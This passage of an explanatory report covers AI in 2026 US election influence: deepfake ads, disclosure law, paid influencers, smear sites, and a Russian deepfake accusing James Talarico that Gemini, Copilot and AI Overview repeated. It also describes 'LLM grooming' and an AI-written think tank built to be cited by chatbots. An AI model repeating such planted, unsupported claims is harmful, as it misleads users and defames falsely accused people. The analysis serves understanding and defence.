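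Election results can't show how much AI-made ads affected the vote. Advertisers attack the opponents they fear most, so a candidate targeted by many deepfakes may already have been a strong one, and many things besides advertising hurt Republicans in 2026. The results do rule out AI-made ads reliably overcoming a bad year for a party. They don't rule out a shift of a point or less, which is as much as most political advertising could be expected to produce.

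Experiments can isolate a single video's effect on what people believe. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025), Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger presented Americans with an invented scandal about a politician as a deepfake video, an audio recording or a written headline. Nearly half of those who watched the video believed it, but the recording and the headline were about as convincing. On that evidence, a deepfake ad is dangerous in much the same way as any other false ad.

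AI labels seem to hurt the advertiser. In 2024, researchers at New York University's Center on Technology Policy tested ads for fictional candidates with the AI disclaimers that some states require. Viewers thought less of the candidate who ran the ad, mainly when it attacked an opponent. Advertisers who use AI face this penalty only if they label the ad, which may help explain why so few did so voluntarily.

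In a poll by the foundation of the consultants' association, 95 percent of likely voters called it unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said, and about 84 percent objected even to a campaign using AI to imitate its own candidate's voice. A November 2025 study by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, found that campaigns were avoiding generative AI because they feared such a reaction. A year later, many advertisers had evidently decided that the risk was worth taking.

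The condition for a profitable lie in the first section helps explain the change. The chance of exposure p is already high for an open attack ad, because the sponsor's name is on it and the victim and the press are watching. That leaves the loss L, which is small if the sponsor's own supporters don't mind. It can be smaller still for an outside group, which isn't on the ballot, and the candidate who benefits may have had nothing to do with the ad. Such groups do much of the attacking. Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026), which draws on federal filings, found that 68 percent of the outside money in House and Senate races went against a candidate rather than for one.

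A false ad can also do damage without changing a vote. Ridout points out that candidates may have to spend time rebutting falsehoods instead of explaining their policies, and that some voters will respond to the confusion by believing nothing.

### What US law reveals about the sponsor

Federal law on political ads deals mainly with who paid for them. Political committees must put their names on their ads and report their spending and larger donors to the Federal Election Commission. Semblen calculated from these filings that outside groups spent $3.69 billion on the 2026 congressional races and that their 25 largest individual donors gave at least $1.03 billion.

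The rules have large gaps. Some nonprofit groups can buy political ads without naming most of their donors, and the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, says that spending from undisclosed sources keeps breaking records. Tuquero describes Citizens for Sanity as a nonprofit, so viewers can learn that it paid for the song but perhaps not who funds the group. Payments to influencers can go entirely undisclosed.

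Viewers also can't tell from the sponsor's name whether the footage is real. No federal rule requires AI disclaimers on political ads. The Federal Communications Commission restricted AI voices in robocalls after one imitated President Biden's voice in January 2024, but that ruling doesn't cover television or online ads (Tuquero, 2024, *'Not the AI election'*). Google and Meta have asked advertisers to disclose some uses of AI. Researchers at CSMaP, a New York University centre that studies social media and politics, couldn't search the two companies' public archives for labelled ads, so they had to read through the ads one at a time.

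The number of states with laws on AI in election material rose from 16 in 2024 to about 30 in 2026. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) cites a count of at least 29 states that prohibit or restrict its use. Some require a disclaimer, while others ban certain deepfakes for a set period before the vote. Texas makes it a crime to publish a political deepfake in the 30 days before an election. The Citizens for Sanity ads came out in June, almost five months before polling day, so the ban did not apply to them. A 2025 Texas bill that would have required disclaimers did not become law (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

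### Why US courts protect false political speech

A state can't simply ban false claims in politics. The leading case is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, lied at a public meeting about having won the Medal of Honor and was charged under a federal law that made such lies a crime. The Supreme Court struck the law down by six votes to three. Four of the six justices held that a statement does not lose First Amendment protection merely because it is false. They said the government can punish lies that cause a recognised legal harm, as in fraud, perjury and defamation, but should otherwise prefer to answer them, for instance by publishing a list of real medal winners. The other two applied a test more lenient towards the government and reached the same result. They warned that punishing false statements is especially risky in politics, where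 officials could prosecute only their opponents' lies.

A court case in California tested how far this protection extends to deepfakes. In 2024 the state passed one law against distributing materially deceptive AI-made election content in the months around a vote, and another requiring large platforms to remove or label such content. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement imitating Kamala Harris's voice, challenged both laws, and X and other platforms joined the litigation. In August 2025, Judge John Mendez of the federal district court in Sacramento ruled that the first law violated the First Amendment and that the second conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post.

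The first law had exempted labeled parody, but the label had to be as large as the biggest text in the video. Mendez noted in an earlier ruling that the label would have filled the whole screen on Kohls's video. His decisions don't bind courts in other states, and a law with a smaller label and a narrower definition of deception might survive. The Supreme Court has been much more willing to uphold rules requiring disclosure of who funded an ad. In *Citizens United* (2010), the decision that freed corporations to spend on elections, eight of the nine justices upheld the requirement that sponsors identify themselves.

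### Europe's stricter rule and the platforms' exit

The European Union went much further on funding with its regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025. Every political ad needs a label that names the sponsor and gives access to a notice of how much the sponsor paid, which election the ad concerns and whether it targets particular people. Online advertisers can target people only with data that those people supplied and explicitly agreed to have used for political ads. Sponsors from outside the EU may not buy political ads in the three months before a vote. The regulation does not require ads to be true. Companies that break its rules can be fined up to 6 percent of their annual turnover.

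Google and Meta decided to leave the market before the rules took full effect. Google objected that the definition of political advertising was too broad, and Meta called the requirements unworkable. Paid political messages largely disappeared from the two biggest online advertising systems in Europe, while unpaid political posts remained. This may have hurt small parties most, because they can afford a few hundred euros' worth of online ads but not a television campaign or a large staff to build a following. It also makes hidden payments to influencers more attractive, since their posts can still reach people on the same platforms.

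### Should AI disclaimers be compulsory?

The argument for requiring labels starts from the penalty measured in the New York University experiment. If labels make candidates lose votes, an honest campaign that adds one is at a disadvantage against a rival that doesn't, and only a rule that binds both can remove this disadvantage. Requiring a label also restricts speech less than a ban does, because the ad can still run. And if platforms had to store the labels in a searchable form, researchers could count the ads without depending on news reports.

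Opponents can reply that the use of AI is the wrong test for a label. The Republican committee's video of Talarico reading his real posts would need a disclaimer, but a clip edited without AI to cut "a lock on the door" from his sentence would not. Viewers might then assume that an unlabelled ad is truthful. A broad rule would also put the same warning on an AI-generated stock shot of a handshake as on an invented speech, which would either penalise campaigns for a harmless way to save money or teach viewers to ignore the label. Laboratory tests of warnings, covered in a later section, suggest that a deepfake may still influence viewers who believe the label.

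A narrower rule would meet some of these objections by requiring a label only when an ad realistically shows an identifiable person saying or doing something they did not say or do. It would cover the Paxton ad and exempt the handshake, though courts would still have to decide how obvious a caricature must be to qualify for the exemption. The rule could work on sponsors who buy airtime under their own names, because a regulator can identify and fine them, but the makers of the Russia-linked video about Talarico would have had no reason to comply.

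## Influencers and articles paid for by hidden sponsors

US election advertisers usually have to put their names on their ads, but a sponsor can stay hidden by paying somebody else to make the argument. Philip Dowdell reported in *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (Model Republic, November 2026) that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to promote articles, most of which were friendly to the AI industry. The campaigns had gone on for over a year and appeared to run through Urban Legend, a marketing firm that works with right-wing influencers.

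Model Republic belongs to The Midas Project, a campaign group critical of AI companies, so it has an interest in the story. It also published its data, which lets others check the links behind its claims.

Dowdell found at least two dozen campaigns about AI, each promoting a different web page. The most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI are "woke" and that the Trump administration is right about AI chips and China, including Nvidia's sales there. Only three of the promoted articles took a cautious view of AI. Most of the more than 8,000 posts that Dowdell traced to Urban Legend were about other subjects, and some of its campaigns conflicted with one another.

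### From the client to the click

The arrangement seems to work like this:

1. A client pays Urban Legend to bring readers to a web page.
2. Each influencer gets a personal shortened link to the page and posts it.
3. A reader who clicks passes through a tracking address, mycreator.studio, which carries a code for the influencer and the campaign. The reader then lands on the article almost instantly.
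4. Urban Legend pays the influencer a fee for each "conversion", which may be a click, a sign-up or a donation.

The payment terms come from a December 2023 contract that Dowdell found in an archived copy of the company's software. *WIRED* magazine had also reported that Urban Legend paid per click or action.

Paying by results moves the risk of a dull post from the client to the influencer. At a hypothetical rate of 50 cents a click, a post that attracts 2,000 clicks earns $1,000 and one that attracts 20 earns $10. The influencer therefore has a reason to use the wording that gets the most clicks, whether or not it is accurate. The client learns how many people opened the article but not how many it persuaded, since a click from an angry opponent counts as much as any other.

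The article that an influencer promotes may also be paid for. Trending Politics had filed four of its five promoted articles as sponsored. Upward News, which sells advertisements in the form of articles, ran an unsigned piece praising the sale of Nvidia chips to China, and Urban Legend created its first link to it within two and a half hours. At Lyceum, a site launched in June 2026, every unsigned policy editorial in the first two months was tied to an Urban Legend campaign. Dowdell reports that the same account's other editorials were rated as largely AI-generated, although such ratings can be wrong. A reader could easily mistake the influencer and the article for independent sources when one sponsor had paid for both.

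### What the links establish

The link records are strong evidence that Urban Legend ran the tracking. Many of the links led to pages whose addresses listed "urban_legend" as the source of the visit, and no address listed another source without also listing Urban Legend. In 2021 the same tracking address handled links from an older Urban Legend domain. One creator who used that domain confirmed to *WIRED* that they had a contract with the company.

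Dowdell inferred payment from the contract and from the behaviour of an influencer who shared over 100 of the links and publicly invited others to sign up with Urban Legend and become "a paid influencer". No link is proof of payment, but the inference is reasonable because a firm has little need to count each person's clicks unless it rewards people for them. The inference is weaker for any single post, since an influencer might share a link without earning anything from it.

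The clients are much harder to identify. One post disclosed that it was an ad and named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group linked to Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks. Several campaigns helped Nvidia, for instance by sharing an interview with Jensen Huang, who had resigned as its chief executive days before Dowdell's report. But an ally could have paid for those campaigns, so they do not show that Nvidia was a client. Urban Legend declined to comment, and the three websites did not respond.

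Some of the coverage was less careful and stated the payments as fact in its headlines. Examples are *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export* (Udinmwen, 2026) and *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (Radauskas, 2026), although the second article's summary includes the word "allegedly".

Model Republic had less evidence in January 2026, when about a dozen conservative accounts attacked a bill that would let Congress block exports of advanced AI chips to US adversaries. Its article *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* relied on similar wording across the posts, including a typo that two accounts shared. One post blamed the bill on "degenerate Democrats", though a Republican had introduced it and every co-sponsor was a Republican. Model Republic accepted that like-minded people might have passed around the same talking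 points. Nvidia and the accounts it could reach did not respond to its questions. Shared wording suggests a common source but, unlike a personal tracking link, doesn't show that somebody was counting the results.

### What the sponsor buys

Followers have read or watched an influencer for years and have some idea of what the influencer stands for. A language model can write the article for a few cents, but it can't supply that history. Donald Trump Jr. and Kash Patel, now the director of the FBI, were both posting Urban Legend links until November 2024, and they have more influence with conservative readers than a new account could. The cheaper alternative is to invent the supporters. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, published six days before Dowdell's report, described a network that did this.

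Prices reflect the difference. Influenceable, a rival of Urban Legend, reportedly paid influencers $1,000 or more per post in 2025 to criticise a plan to stop people buying soda with food benefits. The Daily Wire, citing a *New York Times* investigation, lists payments by Katie Porter's campaign for governor of California. A news article on the California State Senate website lists payments by a rival candidate, Tom Steyer. The table compares these payments with Musser's estimate for AI-written posts.

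| What the buyer got | Price |
|---|---|
| A short post from a language model | under $0.03 |
| A video by a small creator for Steyer, at the rate first offered | $10 |
| A post by a conservative influencer, through Influenceable | $1,000 or more |
| One post for Porter by a TikTok creator with 9.5 million followers | $25,000 |
| Work for Steyer by an influencer with 14.3 million TikTok followers | $100,000 |

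A celebrity's post takes little more work than an unknown person's, so sponsors must be paying mostly for the audience and its trust. AI has made the item in the first row cheaper and may also make the second cheaper, but it has no obvious effect on the last two.

Sponsors can also buy an audience for an invented person. The shopping app Temu paid to promote posts by Ya Lili, an apparently fake creator, on Facebook and Instagram, where people saw them more than a billion times in 16 months (Fortune, 2026). But shoppers need little trust in Ya Lili to click on a cheap product, and people need more trust to follow political advice. A research review on MediaWell describes a swift backlash when a large technology company seemed to be manufacturing relatable personalities, because audiences had come to value real experience highly.

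### Why the influencer risks little

In the first section, a commentator with 2,000 to lose and a 0.3 chance of exposure needed a fee of more than 600 to repeat a lie. If the payment is well hidden and the chance of exposure is only 0.02, the expected loss falls to 40, which income from a modest number of clicks would cover.

The loss L may also be smaller than it seems. Followers who already agree with a post may not mind that somebody paid for it, and an influencer who shares the blame with 80 others gets less attention. The sponsor is even safer because it is harder to identify. Dowdell could name many of the influencers from their public posts, but for most campaigns he could only suggest who the client was.

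Hidden payment is common on the left as well. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the influencer @joshtheprogressive received money from at least seven politicians or groups supporting them in the 2026 campaign and did not always tell his viewers. Current Affairs' *How Top “Progressive” Influencers Compromised Their Independence* discusses a fund that secretly supported Democratic influencers. Some paid creators have no political following to protect. The *Times* found a woman in Kansas City, Missouri, who posted complaints about living costs in Michigan and, the next day, in Wisconsin.

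### Products need a disclosure, but opinions often don't

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has guidelines on endorsements. Anyone who endorses a product must clearly disclose a connection with the seller that the audience would not expect and that could affect how much they trust the endorsement. Payment per click is such a connection. Both the advertiser and an agency that arranged the post can be liable for a missing disclosure.

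The FTC regulates commerce, so its rules generally don't cover endorsements of candidates or policies. An influencer who earns a fee for each click on a protein powder advertisement has to disclose it, but probably wouldn't have to disclose the same fee for a post praising chip exports, because that post doesn't advertise a product to readers.

Election law covers some of the remaining cases. Federal campaigns must report payments to influencers, but the Federal Election Commission has not required influencers to say in their posts that a campaign paid them. Its rules also concern elections, and most of the Urban Legend campaigns on AI were about policy. Federal lobbying law doesn't cover those campaigns either, because it applies to people paid to contact officials, not people paid to stir up the public.

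A few states go further. Texas adopted a disclosure rule for paid political posts in 2024, after influencers recruited by Influenceable defended Ken Paxton during his impeachment. California also has one, but the *Times* found several posts supporting Porter that lacked the required notice. Campaigns can also disclose voluntarily. ProMarket (2021) notes that influencers working for Michael Bloomberg's presidential campaign marked their posts as sponsored.

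### The defence of paid advocacy

A paid opinion can still be sincere. Lawyers, lobbyists and campaign staff argue for pay, and many believe what they say. An influencer who already favoured chip exports may welcome a fee for saying so, and a sponsored article may be accurate. The US Constitution protects paid political speech as well as unpaid.

The First Amendment protects some anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a state ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, partly because people with unpopular views may fear retaliation. A hidden sponsor could also argue that being named would expose it to retaliation.

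Readers of an unsigned leaflet know that its source is hidden, but an influencer's followers see a familiar name and have no reason to suspect a sponsor. Even if 20 influencers sincerely believe what they say about an obscure export rule, that doesn't explain why they all raise it in the same week. ProMarket compares undisclosed political posts to payola, the secret payments that record companies made to radio presenters. A presenter may have liked the record anyway, but listeners took frequent play as a sign that it was popular.

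Fang (2025), a journalist, argues that the public should support influencers who disclose their financial relationships and question those who don't. Sincere influencers could still make the same arguments after disclosing, though their fees might fall because sponsors pay partly for the appearance of independence.

### When the speaker doesn't know the sponsor

In September 2024, US prosecutors charged two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT over a scheme that hid the sponsor even from some of the people being paid. The US Department of Justice's *Two RT Employees Indicted for Covertly Funding and Directing U.S. Company* puts the amount at nearly $10 million. The money went to a Tennessee company, since identified as Tenet Media, which published videos by well-known American commentators. According to Byline Times (2024), it passed through shell companies in Turkey, the United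 Arab Emirates and Mauritius, disguised as payments for electronics.

Prosecutors did not accuse the commentators of wrongdoing. CBS News' *U.S. says Russia funded media company that paid right-wing influencers millions* reports that prosecutors alleged the two RT employees and Tenet's founders had deceived two of the commentators about where the money came from. Those two had more than 2.4 million and 1.3 million YouTube subscribers. Commentators who are deceived this way can't ask for a higher fee to cover the risk to their reputations, because they don't know about the risk. The law is also much stricter about work for foreign governments than for domestic sponsors. People and companies that do political work in the US for a foreign government generally have to register with the Justice Department, and Tenet had not.

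The videos had over 16 million views on YouTube, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *US authorities indict two RT employees for covertly funding Russian propaganda*. That works out to roughly $600 per thousand views, compared with the $28 per thousand impressions that the Democratic presidential campaigns paid on Facebook that year. A video view is worth more than an ad impression, and Tenet also posted on other platforms, but RT clearly paid far more than the usual cost of reaching an audience.

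The effect of RT's spending is less clear. Bridgman, Abrahams and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Russian Funding of US and Canadian Political Influencers* that Russia had picked people who were already pro-Russian or divisive and given them more resources. They found no evidence that Tenet had influenced Canadian politicians. If the commentators would have said much the same anyway, the money mainly increased their output rather than changing their message.

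### Smear articles for hire

Hidden sponsors can also buy attacks. Journalists use the term "pink slime" for websites that look like local newspapers but carry propaganda or paid stories. *Information wars*, an investigation for the London newspaper *City AM* (Dinneen, 2026), quotes correspondence with a man who runs one. He said he "gladly" took money from oligarchs and crypto gambling operators to publish stories, and that "money is equally as important as truth".

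Dinneen had already investigated a site called the London Post in *The mysterious media moguls behind London's pink slime propaganda machine*. The site had about 23,000 articles under a single generic byline, most of them apparently copied from press releases and some with signs of AI. Long attacks on Uzbek and Russian businessmen appeared among routine stories, such as supermarket openings. DCWeekly used the same kind of padding, which cost almost nothing to produce even before AI. Dinneen found no proof of who had ordered the attacks.

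Sellers of planted articles have had price lists for years. *The fake media shakedown* (Aris, 2023) cites a test purchase in which one site offered to plant an article for about $1,700 in bitcoin. Public relations firms told Aris that victims often had to pay up to $20,000 to have such articles removed. The figures come from different sources, but they suggest that an article can do its target far more harm than it costs to publish.

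An article can do damage even if hardly anyone reads it. Banks search the web for signs of crime before they accept or keep a customer, and little-known businessmen have few other articles to outweigh a bad one. One victim told Aris that banks froze the company's accounts immediately after an article made a false accusation of arms dealing. *Russian propaganda website hit with record ‘pink slime’ payout at High Court* (Dinneen, 2026) reports that, in a libel suit the publisher didn't contest, a judge accepted that a London Post article had contributed to an Uzbek businessman's companies losing their banking services.

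Steven Buckley, a lecturer in digital media, told Dinneen that a couple of articles might be enough to get an account flagged in some countries. Dinneen suggests that the same story, repeated across many sites and languages, could also shape the summaries that AI search tools write about a person. A smear meant to influence those summaries doesn't need to come from a trusted influencer.

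## A fake accusation in the Texas Senate race and the chatbots that repeated it

In October 2026, a false accusation against James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, spread from an unknown X account to the answers of Google's and Microsoft's AI tools in about a day. Republican groups had already attacked Talarico with AI-made ads. In two videos, a man who appeared to be a former pupil accused Talarico, once a schoolteacher, of abusing him.

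The accusation was false. The fact-checking site Lead Stories phoned the real former pupil for its article *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026). He said that he was not the man in the videos and that Talarico had never behaved improperly towards him. He thought somebody had taken his pictures from Facebook.

### The first 28 hours

Exact times are available for much of the first day because X builds the time of posting into each post's ID number and Lead Stories saved dated copies of the pages it used. The morning test in the table comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks false claims.

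| Texas time | Hours after the post | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October, 10:10 a.m. | 0 | The account posts the accusation |
| 21 October, morning | almost 24 | NewsGuard finds three AI tools repeating it |
| 21 October, 11:54 a.m. | 25.7 | Lead Stories saves a copy of the post |
| 21 October, 1:01 p.m. | 26.9 | Lead Stories saves a news search that shows no report from an established outlet |
| 21 October, 1:45 p.m. | 27.6 | NewsGuard's article debunking the video is online |

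The post appeared the day after early voting began in Texas. The account was created in September, according to Sellers (2026) in *Russian Propaganda Operation Hits Talarico with Fake Sex Abuse Video*, published in a partisan newsletter that draws on other outlets' reporting. About 15 marketing bots shared the post first, which made it look popular. Larger political accounts then shared it, including one with more than 185,000 followers.

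X later suspended the account. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that copies of the claim were still online a week after the post, some with hundreds of shares.

The most widely cited figure for the video's spread is 850,000 views in the first 24 hours. YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026) traces it to Alethea, a threat intelligence company, which gave it to the *New York Times*. Some accounts reported the figure as 850,000 people, but one person or bot can view a post several times. Russian operators were inflating view counts on other fake midterm videos that month, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot's *Russia's Bots Manufactured the Number* (2026),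 a machine-written digest of news coverage, cites an estimate that one of those inflated posts had reached only a few thousand real users. A different Russian network, Matryoshka, made those videos, so the estimate doesn't apply directly to the Talarico post, but it does show that a view count can far exceed the number of real viewers.

### An accusation used twice

Within a day, Graphika, a firm that tracks influence operations, had attributed the videos "with high confidence" to Storm-1516, the Russian operation that ran DCWeekly. Researchers at Clemson University and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue reached the same conclusion. They based this partly on the videos' resemblance to the operation's earlier work, which an imitator could copy. Darren Linvill of Clemson also found that accounts sharing the new material had shared the operation's earlier videos, which is harder to imitate.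 The Russian embassy did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, and has previously denied interfering in US elections.

There is also good evidence that AI made the videos. A detection tool scored them 99.1 and 99.8 percent likely to be AI-generated. Such tools make mistakes, but Hany Farid, a Dartmouth College professor who studies deepfakes, also judged the footage likely to be AI-made, and the real former pupil called it "very bad AI". The lip movements didn't fully match the sound.

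Linvill described the 2026 story as "recycled". Storm-1516 had used almost the same one in October 2024 against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, who had also been a teacher. The operation produced a supposed former pupil in that case too. Sellers notes that one of the Walz videos drew millions of views. *WIRED* magazine connected those claims to Storm-1516 at the time.

Choosing a former teacher lets the operation build its story on a real school and real pupils, so anyone who checks the background will find that much of it is true. This harms the pupils too. Another video, also likely made by Storm-1516, used pictures of a woman who had interned for Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio. She told the Associated Press that the statements attributed to her were "completely made up" and that her own reputation was at stake as well as Brown's.

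The US government was less forthcoming than in earlier elections. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which had publicly identified some Russian videos in the past, didn't respond to the Associated Press. Shalev (2026), in *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico. Tonight we’ll fund out if it worked*, found no statement naming Russia from the agency, the FBI or the director of national intelligence by the night before the election. The public warning came from two Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports that they described a wider Russian campaign to discredit candidates for Congress. Voters couldn't see the classified evidence that Warner and Himes had seen, so they had to rely on the word of two politicians from the party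 under attack.

### How a post became an answer

NewsGuard asked several chatbots whether Talarico had been accused of abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. AI Overview, the summary Google places above its search results, also repeated it, though the pages it cited didn't mention the matter. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, describes the test in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Google and Microsoft did not respond to NewsGuard.

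A chatbot with web access answers a question about recent events in roughly three steps. It turns the question into a search, collects some of the pages and posts it finds, and has a language model write an answer from them. The claim almost certainly came in through the search, because the model was trained on text gathered earlier and is very unlikely to have learned of a day-old video that way. The poor quality of the footage would have made little difference to the chatbot, because the post also included the accusation in writing.

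Brandt attributes the failure to a data void, a topic on which little reliable material exists yet, so searches mainly find what a manipulator has supplied. There was plenty of reliable material about Talarico, but almost none about this claim. Lead Stories' news search found nothing almost 27 hours after the post, although it used only one set of search terms and could have missed a report worded differently.

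A simple model shows why the first hours matter so much. Suppose that a search returns f items that repeat a claim and r items that reject it, and that the software gives them all equal weight. The share that supports the claim is

f / (f + r)

If no articles reject the claim (r = 0), the share of sources repeating it is 1, whether the number of posts, f, is 3 or 3,000. With 20 posts repeating the claim and 30 articles rejecting it, the share falls to 0.4. Real systems give more weight to reliable sources, so a single good rebuttal can outweigh many posts once someone publishes it.

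Search engines had the same problem in the 2010s, when they returned Kremlin propaganda on subjects that few reliable sources covered. Many now warn users when results are thin or changing quickly, and Brandt wants chatbots to do the same. A warning seems better than a refusal to answer, because a true accusation can also begin as one person's unsupported post. A chatbot that ignored every such post would help guilty politicians as well as innocent ones.

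The wording of NewsGuard's question made it harder to answer well. Somebody had by then accused Talarico, so "yes" was literally correct, but a good answer also had to say that the accusation came from an unverified account and had no other support. People who have just seen a rumour are likely to ask similar questions.

Brandt argues that chatbots helped the claim reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. This is hard to accept without figures on how many people asked chatbots about it, and nobody has published any. A post can reach people who weren't looking for the claim, while a chatbot mostly repeats it to people who ask, many of whom will have seen it already. Her point about credibility is stronger, because Google and Microsoft have well-established reputations and the X account had none. A doubtful reader who checked the claim with a chatbot could come away more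 convinced.

### Aiming at chatbots or benefiting by accident

Researchers disagree about whether manipulators write for chatbots on purpose. NewsGuard argued in March 2025 that a Moscow-based network called Pravda had "infected" Western AI tools. The network's sites publish more than 3.6 million articles in a single year. When NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false claims that the network had spread, the chatbots repeated the claims 33 percent of the time. Some researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming", which means filling the web with text so that large language models (LLMs) will absorb it in training or find it in a search.

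Maxim Alyukov and colleagues challenged this interpretation later in 2025 in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They questioned four chatbots. Only 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked websites, usually with a note that the source was disputed. These references tended to appear on subjects that better sources had not covered. Alyukov's team concluded that information gaps explained the results better than successful grooming.

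The two rates differ partly because the questions differed. NewsGuard began with claims that the network was known to have published, which is a good way to find failures but overstates how often an ordinary user would encounter one. The Harvard study was small and could have missed failures on subjects it didn't cover. Neither test can show whether an article's author wrote it for people or for software, because a chatbot would find it either way.

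The explanations also overlap, since a manipulator who wants to influence chatbots would do best to look for a data void, but they point to different remedies. If grooming is the main problem, AI companies should exclude the networks responsible. Excluding known networks would not have blocked the Talarico video, which came from a month-old X account.

That video more likely reached the chatbots by accident than on purpose. Storm-1516 used a talking face, bots and accounts with large followings, which suit a human audience, and it had told nearly the same story in 2024. Brandt also thinks it is unclear whether the group was aiming at chatbots.

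### A think tank with no named staff

The Hanover Institute for Public Policy is a more likely case of deliberate targeting. It looked like an American research organisation that studied antisemitism. According to Wullman (2026), it published 124 reports in nine days in August 2026, on subjects such as Gaza and antisemitism, using technology designed to get material cited by ChatGPT and other AI tools. The reports came to more than 560,000 words, or about 4,500 each.

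The reports were written with AI so that chatbots would pick them up, according to Gault (2026) in *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*. News of the site first appeared on 14 August. *The Guardian* then investigated and found no legal entity, address, named staff or bylines, as it reported in *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel*. The site's terms of use cited the laws of the state where the institute was established but didn't name the state.

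The money is easier to trace than Urban Legend's because the work fell under the US law that requires agents of foreign governments to register. AIthropology Lab's *Manufacturing the source to manufacture the answer* (2026) describes how Piro, a New York media company, distributed the reports for Havas Media Germany, which was acting for the Israeli government's advertising agency. Piro filed copies with the US Justice Department, which received one of them, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026), on 7 August.

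The filings were public, but the website's readers would not have known to look for them. The institute later added a page about its funding, where it explained that an earlier version had denied any outside money. It maintains that its funder doesn't choose topics, review drafts or approve conclusions.

Responsible Statecraft reports that the Israeli government paid Piro $900,000. Human writers would charge roughly $13,000 for 560,000 words at the low commercial rate that Williams and colleagues used. Careful research would cost far more, and Piro may have done other work for the same fee, but the comparison suggests the client was paying mainly for something other than text. AI's more obvious contribution was speed, at almost 14 reports a day.

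The reports were full of statistics and citations, which language models tend to favour. The institute called the research it cited peer-reviewed and academic, but Responsible Statecraft found that it often cited Israeli government sources, including the army. In *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching*, Orr Bueno (2026) sees the site as part of a shift towards influencing the systems people use to find out what is true.

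It is unclear whether the strategy worked. Wullman reports only that critics say it may shape chatbot answers. Gaza and antisemitism are among the most heavily covered subjects in the world, so the institute had to compete with a lot of established reporting. It would have had a better chance on narrow questions that few others had answered. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes a discouraging precedent, the Russia-linked International Burke Institute, whose posts earned little reach.

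### How often chatbots repeat false claims

NewsGuard supplies the most widely quoted measurements of how often chatbots repeat false claims. It usually takes false claims from its own database and puts each to a chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. Analysts then record whether the answer repeats the claim, rejects it or avoids the question. The overall rate therefore includes answers to requests that most people would never make.

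A 2026 audit listed in NewsGuard's *Reports* found that leading chatbots repeated pro-China false claims 33 percent of the time in Mandarin and 24 percent of the time in English. NewsGuard links the gap to the dominance of Chinese state-sponsored content in Mandarin media. This fits the data void explanation, since the same chatbots gave worse answers where independent sources were scarcer.

Sadeghi (2024), an earlier NewsGuard audit, found a rate of 32 percent for Russian stories from a set of fake local news sites. The audits used different claims, languages and models, so the similar figures don't mean that chatbots have failed to improve. NewsGuard also deliberately chooses falsehoods that are in circulation, so none of these rates is the chance that a chatbot's answer to an ordinary news question will be false.

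NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results. It publishes studies such as *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* on the same website as its products for AI developers, which include a database of false claims and a service called FAILSafe for AI. A high failure rate helps to sell these products. The audits are still worth considering, since anyone can put the same questions to a public chatbot, but independent tests with ordinary users' questions would be more informative.

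### What happened to the claim and the candidate

NewsGuard tested the Talarico claim on a single morning, so we can't tell from the test how long the chatbots went on repeating the accusation or how many people received it. Their answers probably improved once their searches could find fact-checks, but that is a guess based on how the chatbots work. Google and Microsoft had both announced election safeguards in September. Microsoft had also acknowledged that election information "changes quickly and can be incomplete", which fairly describes what went wrong a month later. Courts have begun to consider whether a company is liable for such an answer.

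Talarico won the election two weeks after the video appeared, so it didn't do enough damage to defeat him. Some Texans had already voted, but the video may still have lost him votes, or gained him some from people who resented the attack. The view counts aren't enough to determine its effect, because they don't show who watched, whether those people could vote in Texas or whether they believed it.

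The video was not the only falsehood about Talarico that month. IBTimes UK's *MAGA X Accounts Accused of 'Manufacturing' James Talarico's Hospital Scandal* (2026) describes an analysis that found 605 copied or nearly identical posts spreading a separate false rumour a week earlier, but no independent proof that anyone had coordinated them. To isolate the video's effect, a researcher would have needed to survey similar voters who had and hadn't seen it, preferably before and after the denial, because an accusation can keep influencing people who know it is false.

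## Experiments on accusations that are later corrected

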